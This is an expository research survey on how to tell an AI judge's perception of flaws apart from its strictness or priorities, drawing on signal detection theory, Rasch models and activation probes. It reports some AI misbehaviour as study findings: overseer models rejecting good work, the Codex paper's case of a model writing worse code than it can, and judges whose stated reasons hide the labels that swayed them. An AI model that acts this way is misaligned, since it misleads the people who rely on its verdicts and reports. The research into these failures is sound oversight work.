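Dennett accepts much of the objection that we could test the tasters. If Chase can't re-identify a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we should doubt his claim that Maxwell House tastes as it did six years ago. If he does very well and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his claim is more credible. Dennett thinks such tests can separate the extreme cases but can't settle small shifts, because every response reflects both how the coffee tastes to the taster and how he judges that taste.

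Dennett argues against the idea of private qualities of conscious experience, but a judge's perception need not involve any. It is only an ability, which discrimination tests measure directly. They can show whether a judge can find a wrong figure even if the judge has no conscious experience. Dennett's argument has more force for attributes such as elegance, which may themselves be partly evaluative.

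### Evidence that breaks the tie

In the library example, one judge misses the wrong figure in summary B and another notices it but puts richness first. Both prefer B. Five further tests would separate them:

| Test | Judge that misses the error | Judge that puts richness first |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer: find the yearly saving in the council's report and check a summary against it | Fails | Passes |
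| Separate question: is B's figure correct? | Says yes | Says no |
| Changed instruction: judge accuracy only | Finds A and B equal | Switches to A |
| Edited output: correct the figure in B | B's score stays at 9.8 | B's score rises from 8.2 to 9.2 |
| Internal measurement | Finds no trace of the error | Finds a trace of the error |

Real results are messier than these ideal ones. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) used tests with known answers. Researchers asked two judges to attempt the programming tasks they had been judging, three times each, and marked the solutions with checks the judges never saw. On a task about time intervals, the more expensive judge had praised a bug in the handling of touching intervals. It solved the task only once in three attempts, and its solutions contained versions of the same mistake. The cheaper judge solved the task all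 three times and had resisted the faulty answers. This points to a failure of perception in the expensive judge, although three attempts are very few, and being able to solve a task doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice the same bug in someone else's code. With many items with known answers, signal detection theory can separate a judge's sensitivity from its strictness.

Asking about one attribute at a time can reveal the opposite kind of failure. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could answer that evidence supported a claim, refuted it, or pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side in 44 cases where the evidence was mixed. Asked separately, it recognised the evidence as two-sided in 29 of them and quoted passages from both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 28 of 45 cases. They weren't just saying yes to the question, because they did so in only 8% and 12% of the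 cases where taking a side was right. So in most of the mixed cases the judges could see the conflict and took a side anyway, while the remaining 15 and 17 look more like misses. However, the separate question may have prompted a closer reading, and the paper acknowledges that it can't show what the judge was representing when it gave the original verdict. The question also worked properly for only two of the four judges tested.

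Changing the instructions has a similar weakness. If a judge switches to A when told to consider only accuracy, it must be able to detect the error under the new instruction, but it may have missed it under the old one. Changing the material reveals more about perception. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong when they couldn't see the source text, and 25–57% when they could. The judges had no obvious reason to change their priorities, so much of the difference probably came from what they could check, although a judge without sources might also become more suspicious.

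A judge's response to an edit is again its acuity times the weight it gives the attribute, so an edit works best combined with asking the judge about the attribute separately. The judge's reason for changing its verdict also matters. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges deliberately incomplete records and scored each finding by the judge's stated reason, because a judge could easily flag a document for the wrong reason.

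Researchers can use internal measurements to look for information that the verdict doesn't show. With language models, they can train probes on a judge's activations to check whether it represents an error. With human raters, response times can help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But 0.035 bits is still very little, and a slow response could come from a small difference or from poor eyesight. The participants' acuity varied by a factor of six, so researchers would need to calibrate response times for each rater before using them to tell whether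 the options were close or the rater couldn't see the difference.

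## How can sensitivity be separated from strictness?

When researchers know which answers are flawed, they can use a judge's error rates to estimate how well it tells flawed answers from sound ones, separately from how strict it is. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions about faint or uncertain signals.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

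Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each check 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. The strict judge flags 90 of the flawed answers (hits) and 40 of the sound ones (false alarms). The lenient judge flags 60 of the flawed answers and 10 of the sound ones. Both are right about 150 of the 200 answers, an accuracy of 75%.

In signal detection theory, every answer gives the judge some amount of evidence of a flaw. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound answers and one, further to the right, for flawed answers. The judge flags any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. If H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate, then

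d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 75% |
| Lenient judge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 75% |

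The two judges are equally sensitive. The strict judge's threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint, so it flags answers on weak evidence. The lenient judge's threshold is equally far above it. This difference doesn't show up in accuracy here, and accuracy would be misleading if flawed answers were rare. If 10% of the answers were flawed, the strict judge would be right 63% of the time and the lenient judge 87%, although their sensitivity would be unchanged.

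The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Lynn and Barrett's *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (2014) describes such decisions as combining uncertainty about what one perceives with the risk of responding wrongly. If a missed flaw is as harmful as a false alarm, the two judges do equally well, with 50 errors each. If a missed flaw is twice as harmful, counting it as two errors gives the strict judge a total of 60 and the lenient judge 90.

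People change their thresholds when the penalties for errors change. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button on detecting a faint light. When the experimenter starts fining the person for missed lights, the person presses more often, which raises both hits and false alarms but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

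### Overseers that read an account of the work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to "overseers", AI judges that approve or reject another model's work. Each of the 19 tasks asks for a restaurant that meets several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. The overseer also sees customer reviews. If the restaurant fails a requirement, one of the reviews always reveals it.

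The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant supposedly took. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a four-step summary or a detailed check of each requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong restaurant failed. Five models judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable verdicts.

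An obvious worry is that an impressive trace would persuade the overseers to approve bad recommendations. In fact they caught nearly all the bad ones whatever the trace, but they rejected many more good ones. These are the pooled results when the reviews did not name the restaurants:

| Trace | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
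| Four-step summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed check | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed check with a claim of double-checking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the criterion and left sensitivity intact. The rise in false alarms is well supported, since each step up in the trace multiplied the odds of rejecting a good recommendation by 1.44. The claim about sensitivity is weaker because the errors were easy to catch. A hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers add half a hit and one case before calculating it. With no trace, the overseers missed 1.4% of the bad recommendations, or about 4 out of 285. Had they caught those four, the same calculation would give a d′ of about 3.2 with no trace, and sensitivity would appear to fall to 2.7 as the traces grew. The researchers acknowledge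 that testing whether a trace can hide an error would require less obvious errors.

The effect also depended on the overseer. The false-alarm rate of Qwen3-Next 80B rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

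Many of the false alarms that made overseers look strict came from missing information and had little to do with how much evidence the overseers required. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that the restaurant being reviewed couldn't be identified. Adding the restaurants' names eliminated this reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%.

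The remaining effect looks more like real strictness. Even with the names, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 25% with no trace to 65% with the most elaborate one, and two other models showed the same pattern. These overseers often rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met a requirement, so they treated unproven recommendations as wrong. That might be a sensible policy for approving medicines, but for restaurant recommendations it rejects too many good options. By the researchers' estimate, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, adding a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

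### Temperature and system prompts

The obvious ways to adjust a judge's strictness are to change its settings or its instructions. Two other studies from 2026 used signal detection theory to test such changes, one on answering factual questions and the other on refusing dangerous requests. Neither tested judges, so they are evidence about judging only by analogy.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, varied temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the probability a model gave its own answer as the measure of evidence, so sensitivity meant how well this probability separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli measured sensitivity mainly by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right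 answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Before collecting data, Cacioli registered a prediction that temperature would shift only the criterion, but it changed sensitivity too. For the basic version of Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and raised the AUC from 0.751 to 0.857. The share of questions it got right fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the model hadn't become more knowledgeable. Temperature changes the model's answers as well as the probabilities attached to them, so each setting in effect tested the model on different cases. A judge that writes an assessment before its verdict might have the same problem, because a different temperature could produce a different assessment.

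Cacioli also found that the two bell curves had unequal widths in all 42 conditions, which matters for anyone using the simple formula for d′. Suppose that the curve for flawed answers is 1.67 times as wide as the curve for sound ones, and that their centres are two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart. At a low threshold, a judge might flag 88% of flawed answers and 50% of sound ones, giving a d′ of 1.2. If the same judge raised its threshold until it flagged 50% of flawed answers and 2.3% of sound ones, its d′ would be 2.0. The judge would seem much more sensitive, though it had only become more lenient. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting graded scores and comparing judges over the whole range of thresholds.

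Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied when models refuse requests. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models with eight families of system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before a user's request. Some prompts emphasised answering, while others emphasised refusing or asking for clarification. Each family came in three levels of clarity.

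After allowing for the other factors, the choice of prompt family explained 28.6% of the variation in c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, but only 8.0% of the variation in d′, which measures sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. Clearer prompts lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Differences between models accounted for far more of the variation in d′ than the prompts did.

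If judges respond in the same way, rewriting a judge's instructions would change its strictness but do little to make it more perceptive. However, Cacioli tried prompts that encouraged boldness or caution and found no clean shift in the criterion. The cautious prompt also reduced sensitivity, at least in two small models. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that their d′ doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises a harmful request. A model that recognises the danger but asks a clarifying question is counted as not refusing, which lowers its d′. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses.

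### Separating strictness without an answer key

Judges often give marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence, for which there is no answer key. Specialists in educational testing have long had the same problem with essay markers. One of their solutions, the many-facet Rasch model, uses the fact that several judges have scored the same items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it for summaries as

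log [P(rating k + 1) / P(rating k)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a judge gives the higher of two adjacent ratings rather than the lower. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the judge, δ is the difficulty of the dimension, and τₖ is the threshold between the two ratings. Dimensions are attributes such as coherence or fluency, and high marks are rare on difficult ones.

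Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the dimension being judged has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.3. For a lenient judge with a strictness of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3. For a strict judge with a strictness of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the two marks are equally likely. Only strictness differs between these calculations, so both judges may have perceived the summary in the same way.

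The model estimates all these quantities together. It attributes low marks to the judge when one judge scores nearly every summary lower than the other judges do, and to the summary when nearly every judge scores it low. The model can estimate only relative strictness, because adding 1 to the quality of every summary and 1 to the strictness of every judge leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A panel of lenient judges scoring poor summaries can therefore give the same marks as a panel of strict judges scoring good ones. To fix the scale, researchers need an outside reference, such as human scores for the same summaries.

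The Rasch model also assumes that all judges respond equally sharply to differences in quality. Other item response models, the broader family to which it belongs, drop this assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one called the graded response model, in which the probability of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ))

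Here α is the sharpness of the judge's scores, much like acuity, and the thresholds βₖ reflect its strictness. Choi and colleagues use a separate α and set of thresholds for each wording of the prompt to check whether a typing error or a paraphrase changes how a judge measures. They then compare the qualities estimated from the judge's scores with those estimated from human scores. If both sets cover a similar range but one is shifted, they conclude that the judge is systematically stricter or more lenient. That conclusion needs care because their method assumes an average quality of zero in each fit, so a uniform difference in strictness could appear in the thresholds and leave the estimated qualities almost unchanged.

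### How much do AI judges differ in strictness?

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit whose hypotheses and methods were fixed in advance, reports that AI judges differ greatly in strictness. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model normally scored each essay three times. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet the judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 219 points from every score a judge gave would leave its correlation unchanged.

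Comparing only the two most extreme judges exaggerates how much a typical pair differs, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviation of strictness on the English essays. It was 8 to 15 times as large among the AI judges as among trained human markers. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that didn't identify their markers, so they are a poor guide to how strict a judge should be. Those scores don't affect the 219-point gap, which is between two AI judges.

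All five model version changes in the audit also shifted strictness significantly, by up to 133 points. A school that switched models during the year could mistake such a shift for a decline in its pupils' writing. Agreement with human scores changed too in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only strictness to change. The new versions therefore probably differed in more than strictness.

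Scoring 30 to 100 essays that already had human marks provided enough data to correct most of the correctable error. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It didn't remove disagreements about particular essays, which is what we would expect if they don't come from overall strictness. Averaging repeated scores didn't bring the judges up to human accuracy either.

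A single correction may not be enough if a judge's strictness depends on the question. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, such as whether a comment insults, dehumanises or calls for violence. They placed the models on a scale built from the answers of 11,143 people. All nine models found signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person. This makes them less "severe" in the study's terms, where severity means needing more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

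The models' severity varied between questions. They were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. After examining the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most extreme questions more literally than people do. If so, part of what the Rasch model records as strictness comes from a different understanding of the question.

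Reversing the order of the questions also roughly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would move up to the next more hateful rating for the same comments. The effect was significant only for the four models that ranked lowest on a general index of capability. *CyclicJudge* found a judge whose strictness differed between benchmarks, so an estimate of strictness may be valid only for the questions and format used to produce it.

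### What remains after removing strictness

Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model to test whether AI judges and people agree about quality after accounting for differences in strictness. They had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that eight people had already rated on the same scale across four dimensions. They fitted separate Rasch models to the human and AI ratings, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372.

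Differences in overall strictness can't explain such a low figure, and noise explains little of it, because the estimated reliabilities of the two sets (0.859 and 0.948) would allow a correlation of up to about 0.90. On these summaries, the human ratings were a large part of the problem, so the low figure doesn't show that the AI judges were bad at perceiving quality. Five of the eight human raters were crowd workers and three were experts. Restricting the judges to the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation only from 0.371 to 0.408. Dropping the crowd workers' ratings as well raised it to 0.688.

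Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary were from the Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that something other than quality and the model's general adjustments affected the ratings. On consistency, or whether a summary's facts match the article, 74.7% of the AI judges' cases had a large gap, against 50.8% of the human raters' cases. The pattern reversed on coherence, with 34.8% for the AI judges and 57.3% for the human raters. Checking facts against a long article may be harder for small models than judging whether a text hangs together. But a large gap could also arise if the judges all perceived the same fault and weighted it differently, and the Rasch model can't distinguish between these explanations.

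### When biased perception looks like strictness

The measures d′ and c do not separate perception from preference, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, where a line seems longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. The simulated people judged whether each line was long or short. All of them used the same threshold throughout, and the tails changed only how long the lines appeared.

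The tails had a large effect on c and none on d′, even though the illusion was purely perceptual by design. The tails made short and long lines both look longer or both look shorter, so the lines stayed equally easy to tell apart. An illusion that stretched long lines more than short ones would have changed d′ as well. Witt and colleagues list several published studies in which researchers wrongly treated a shift in c as proof that an effect was not perceptual.

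The same could be true of the two judges of flawed answers. The lenient judge may have a higher threshold, or it may have the same threshold as the strict judge but see every answer as about one standard deviation less flawed. Both explanations predict a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40% for the strict judge, and rates of 60% and 10% for the lenient one. Rasch models have the same limitation, because a judge that overestimates the quality of everything it reads will get the same score for strictness as a judge with low standards.

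Experts can disagree about the right explanation even in a simple case. Two-thirds of a group of consciousness researchers thought the person in the dark room would not experience the light more often after the fines began. The question is more practical for an AI judge, because it concerns what the judge can report, not what it experiences. Researchers could ask the judge for a count of the errors in each answer as well as a verdict. A judge that reports errors in sound answers has biased perception, while one that counts correctly but rejects answers with a single trivial error is strict. But the count is itself a response, so it also depends on the judge's threshold for calling something an error.

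### Priorities can lower d′

Preference includes priorities as well as strictness, and priorities can affect the measure of sensitivity itself. The judge that puts richness first could perceive every attribute perfectly and still give verdicts that detect wrong figures poorly. If a wrong figure takes 5 marks off a summary's accuracy, and the judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.2, the overall score falls by only 1. If richness varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 2 marks, its weight of 0.8 moves the overall score by a standard deviation of 1.6. The d′ of the judge's verdicts for detecting wrong figures is then 1 / 1.6, or about 0.6. With the task-setter's weights, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for richness, the same perception would give a d′ of 4 / 0.4 = 10.

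Two judges can perceive errors equally well, but if one gives wrong figures little weight in its overall verdict, d′ alone would suggest that it can barely detect them. Signal detection theory therefore gives clearer results when a judge answers a narrow question about one attribute than when it gives an overall verdict.

Errors in the reference labels lower d′ too. If 10% of the "flawed" labels and 10% of the "sound" labels were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its d′ would be about 2.6, close to the overseers' score on restaurant recommendations. When the label is another person's verdict, as it usually is for coherence, a low d′ may reflect that person's preferences as much as the judge's perception.

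## Does a judge know more than its verdict says?

A judge that keeps accepting summaries with wrong figures may still detect the errors as it reads. To show this, researchers need evidence that the judge could have given the right verdict. They also need evidence that it could tell which verdict the user wanted, to rule out a misunderstanding of the task.

### A criterion from code generation

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, contains an early version of this test. The paper considers whether a model might write worse code than it can. Codex had learned to continue text, so a prompt full of bugs might lead it to produce more bugs, however well it could program.

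Under the paper's criterion, a model is misaligned with a user's intent if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B. An ability that the model doesn't normally show still counts if researchers can bring it out with a better prompt or by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or if the model performs another task that requires it. The criterion is sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet it may still be misaligned.

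The researchers put three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. The researchers assumed that it could also tell what the user wanted, because they supposed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy prompts had simply confused the model, but thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in its training data.

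In the library example, the judge that puts richness first would meet the criterion if a small prompt change led it to reject summary B for the wrong figure, and if it could tell that this task-setter cares mostly about accuracy. If it could find the wrong figure but had misunderstood the instructions, it would need clearer ones. The judge that misses the error wouldn't meet the criterion unless some method brought out an ability to find it.

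### How a probe works

Prompting and fine-tuning both change what the judge does. A probe looks for information in the judge as it stands:

1. Researchers give the judge pairs of answers with known labels. They record its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, at the point where it is about to state a verdict.
2. They use some of the pairs to train a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The judge itself doesn't change.
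3. They test the classifier on the remaining pairs and compare its accuracy with that of the judge's own verdicts.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression,

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

where each h is an activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With two activations of 0.8 and −0.3, weights of 2 and 1, and b = 0, the sum is 1.3 and the probe gives A a probability of 79%.

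Researchers keep probes simple because activations carry a lot of information about the text itself. A large classifier could learn to judge the text from that information, and its success would reveal little about the judge. A probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations is limited to what the judge has already computed in a fairly accessible form. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) found that such probes were more accurate than judgements from the same models' written answers or output probabilities.

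### What a whole-number score leaves out

Some of the information missing from a verdict is easy to recover. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve judges' scores for single answers with GPT-4's preferences between pairs. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same score in more than 40% of pairs.

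The judge's probabilities can separate answers that its scores don't. Suppose it puts 60% on a score of 8 and 40% on a 9 for one answer, and 90% on an 8 and 10% on a 9 for another. Its most likely score is 8 both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 8.1. Girrbach and colleagues tested such averages and also trained probes on the judges' activations. These are the average accuracies on ten benchmarks of paired answers, with ties between scores broken at random:

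| Judge | Score out of 10 | Probability-weighted score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | Did not follow the prompt | 0.73 |

Part of the probes' gain comes from avoiding ties, which were broken at random, so the judges' internal representations didn't necessarily contradict their verdicts. Whole-number scores were too coarse to express small differences that the judges had detected. Probes lost their advantage when the task was to match ratings of single answers. For Phi-4, the average correlation with the reference ratings was 0.46 for the probe and 0.59 for ordinary scores. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that training on "good" and "bad" labels pushed the probe's scores towards the extremes.

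### LLMBar and JudgeBench

A probe that contradicts the verdict would be stronger evidence of unused information. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for such cases in 50 open-weight judges, mainly on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is designed to look better. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges were responding to something that tended to favour the worse answer. On LLMBar's easier pairs, the median judge was right 89% of the time.

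A probe on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels in 84.6% of the adversarial cases. In a smaller comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram gave a simpler probe and a light form of fine-tuning the same 256 human labels. The figures are averages over four judges:

| | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| Probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
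| Fine-tuned judge | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 |

On LLMBar, the probe could only recombine what was already in the activations, so they must have contained information that the verdicts didn't reflect. Fine-tuning does change the judge, but 256 examples are few enough that the improvement would count as evidence of an existing ability under the Codex criterion. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the right answer, neither method helped. The natural explanation is that these judges hadn't computed which answer was better, so there was little information to recover.

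A failed probe isn't enough to establish that a judge has no information beyond its verdicts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the probe did worse than the verdicts, but fine-tuning on the same labels did better. The probe may have been too simple to read the relevant information, or fine-tuning may have taught the judges what the labellers counted as safe. The JudgeBench result is stronger evidence that the information is missing because both methods failed, although more labels might have produced a gain.

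It also conflicts with the earlier study. Girrbach and colleagues report probe accuracies of 0.88 to 0.90 on JudgeBench for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, but those figures may be in the wrong column. Changing the scale from ten points to five appears to raise the same judges' accuracy on JudgeBench from about 0.6 to 0.8, which is hard to believe. A mix-up between columns wouldn't affect the averages over all ten benchmarks.

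The LLMBar judges' ability to tell what the user wanted is less certain. Mukherjee and Sitaram prompted judges to ignore length and position. Across six judges and four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 0.568 to 0.617, while a probe reached 0.682. The instruction helped a little, as it did with Codex. The judges may have understood it but failed to act on it, or they may have been unable to separate length from quality even when told to.

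### Whose preference does the probe recover?

The main objection is that a probe trained on human labels may learn what the labellers prefer. Suppose the activations of the judge that puts richness first encode that summary A is accurate and summary B is rich. A probe trained on the task-setter's choices would learn to weight accuracy heavily and would rank A higher. The probe would show that the judge's activations encode both attributes, but the priorities would come from the task-setter, and the judge may never have favoured A.

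The LLMBar result can therefore support a claim about perception, but it doesn't show that the judges reached the right verdict internally and then gave a different one. Cao and colleagues did something similar when they kept judges' attribute comparisons and refitted the weights to reference labels. A probe for a checkable fact, such as whether a summary gives the wrong figure for a saving, would avoid much of the problem because the label wouldn't depend on anyone's priorities.

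The probe may also learn a shortcut. On adversarial LLMBar, always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than Mukherjee and Sitaram's simpler probe, which scored 75.8% across the 50 judges. Across eight benchmarks, probes gained most where length alone predicted the labels best, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A bias towards length may distort verdicts most on those benchmarks, leaving more information unused. But a probe that had only learned how length relates to quality in each benchmark would show much the same pattern.

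As a control, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes weren't powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels. They also removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training. This lowered the stronger probe's accuracy on LLMBar from 84.6% to 68.6%, while the same procedure with shuffled labels gave 50.7%. On pairs balanced for length, the simpler probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. Much of the headline gain therefore seems to depend on surface features, but a substantial part doesn't seem to depend on the nine they measured.

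Transfer to other datasets is a harder test. If a judge had a single internal sense of quality, a probe that found it on one benchmark should work on others. But a probe trained on LLMBar lowered agreement by 29 percentage points on RewardBench 2. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the judge's verdicts in only one of eight cases. A probe trained on data pooled across datasets gained about 3 points on a dataset outside its training data. Girrbach and colleagues had more success with a large and varied training set, and their averages in the table above come mostly from benchmarks that the probes were not trained on.

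Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained an "auditor" on 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth, using none of that judge's labels. On LLMBar it beat the held-out judge's verdicts by 7.7 points on average, compared with nearly 30 for a probe trained on the judge itself. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 it did slightly worse than the verdicts. Adding answer length raised the LLMBar gain to 32 points, but on that benchmark length alone is nearly enough to identify the correct answer. These results show that different judges encode some of the same information. They don't resolve the objection about labellers' preferences, because the auditor learned from human labels through the other 49 judges.

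Methods that use no human labels give better evidence on this question. The probability-weighted scores involve no training, so Phi-4's improvement from 0.74 to 0.80 can't come from learning the labellers' tastes. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes to separate strong models' answers from weak models' answers. For Phi-4, these probes averaged 0.79, almost the same as probes trained on preference data. The strong-versus-weak probes could have learned to recognise the strong models' style, but they were not trained directly on the preferences used to test them.

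### Did the judge use the information?

Information can be present in a judge's activations without contributing to its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore distinguish three claims: that a probe can read the information, that changing certain activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They argue for the first two and leave the third open, so they avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer.

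To test the second claim, the researchers ran judges on a pair of answers and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the same pair with the answers in the opposite order. In the median judge, the swap began to flip the verdict 58% of the way through the network. A direct reading of the layers matched the final verdict only from 91% of the way through, so the verdict was forming well before it was readable. But judges whose verdicts formed earlier didn't gain more from a probe, so the two findings may concern separate parts of the computation.

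Other interventions reduced the biases themselves. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Mukherjee and Sitaram also removed a direction in the activations that represented length. This changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not change agreement with human labels.

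That last result counts against the simplest explanation of the LLMBar results, which is that the judge has worked out which answer is better but a preference for length overrides that judgement. If so, removing the preference should have improved the verdicts. Perhaps another bias took over, or the intervention also damaged something useful. The judges may also have registered the relevant attributes but never combined them into a judgement of which answer was better, and the probe may have done the combining.

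### Reasons that leave out the cause

Reading a judge's written reasons takes much less effort than probing it, but the reasons can omit things that affected the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to pairs of answers. For example, they labelled one answer as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, or labelled one as written by an expert. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and swapped the labels without changing the texts.

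On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. The date must therefore have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. GPT-4o also chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when those labels were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sensitive to dates. On the stories, however, it chose the first one 83% of the time when the labels credited the first story to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when they were swapped. Both judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness in their reasons, and neither ever mentioned a label.

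Using the date is sometimes reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be outdated. That defence is weaker for short stories, and it doesn't explain why the judges left the date out of their reasons. The format may partly explain the omission, because the prompt asked judges to choose first and then give a brief reason. A judge that reasoned before choosing might have mentioned the labels more often.

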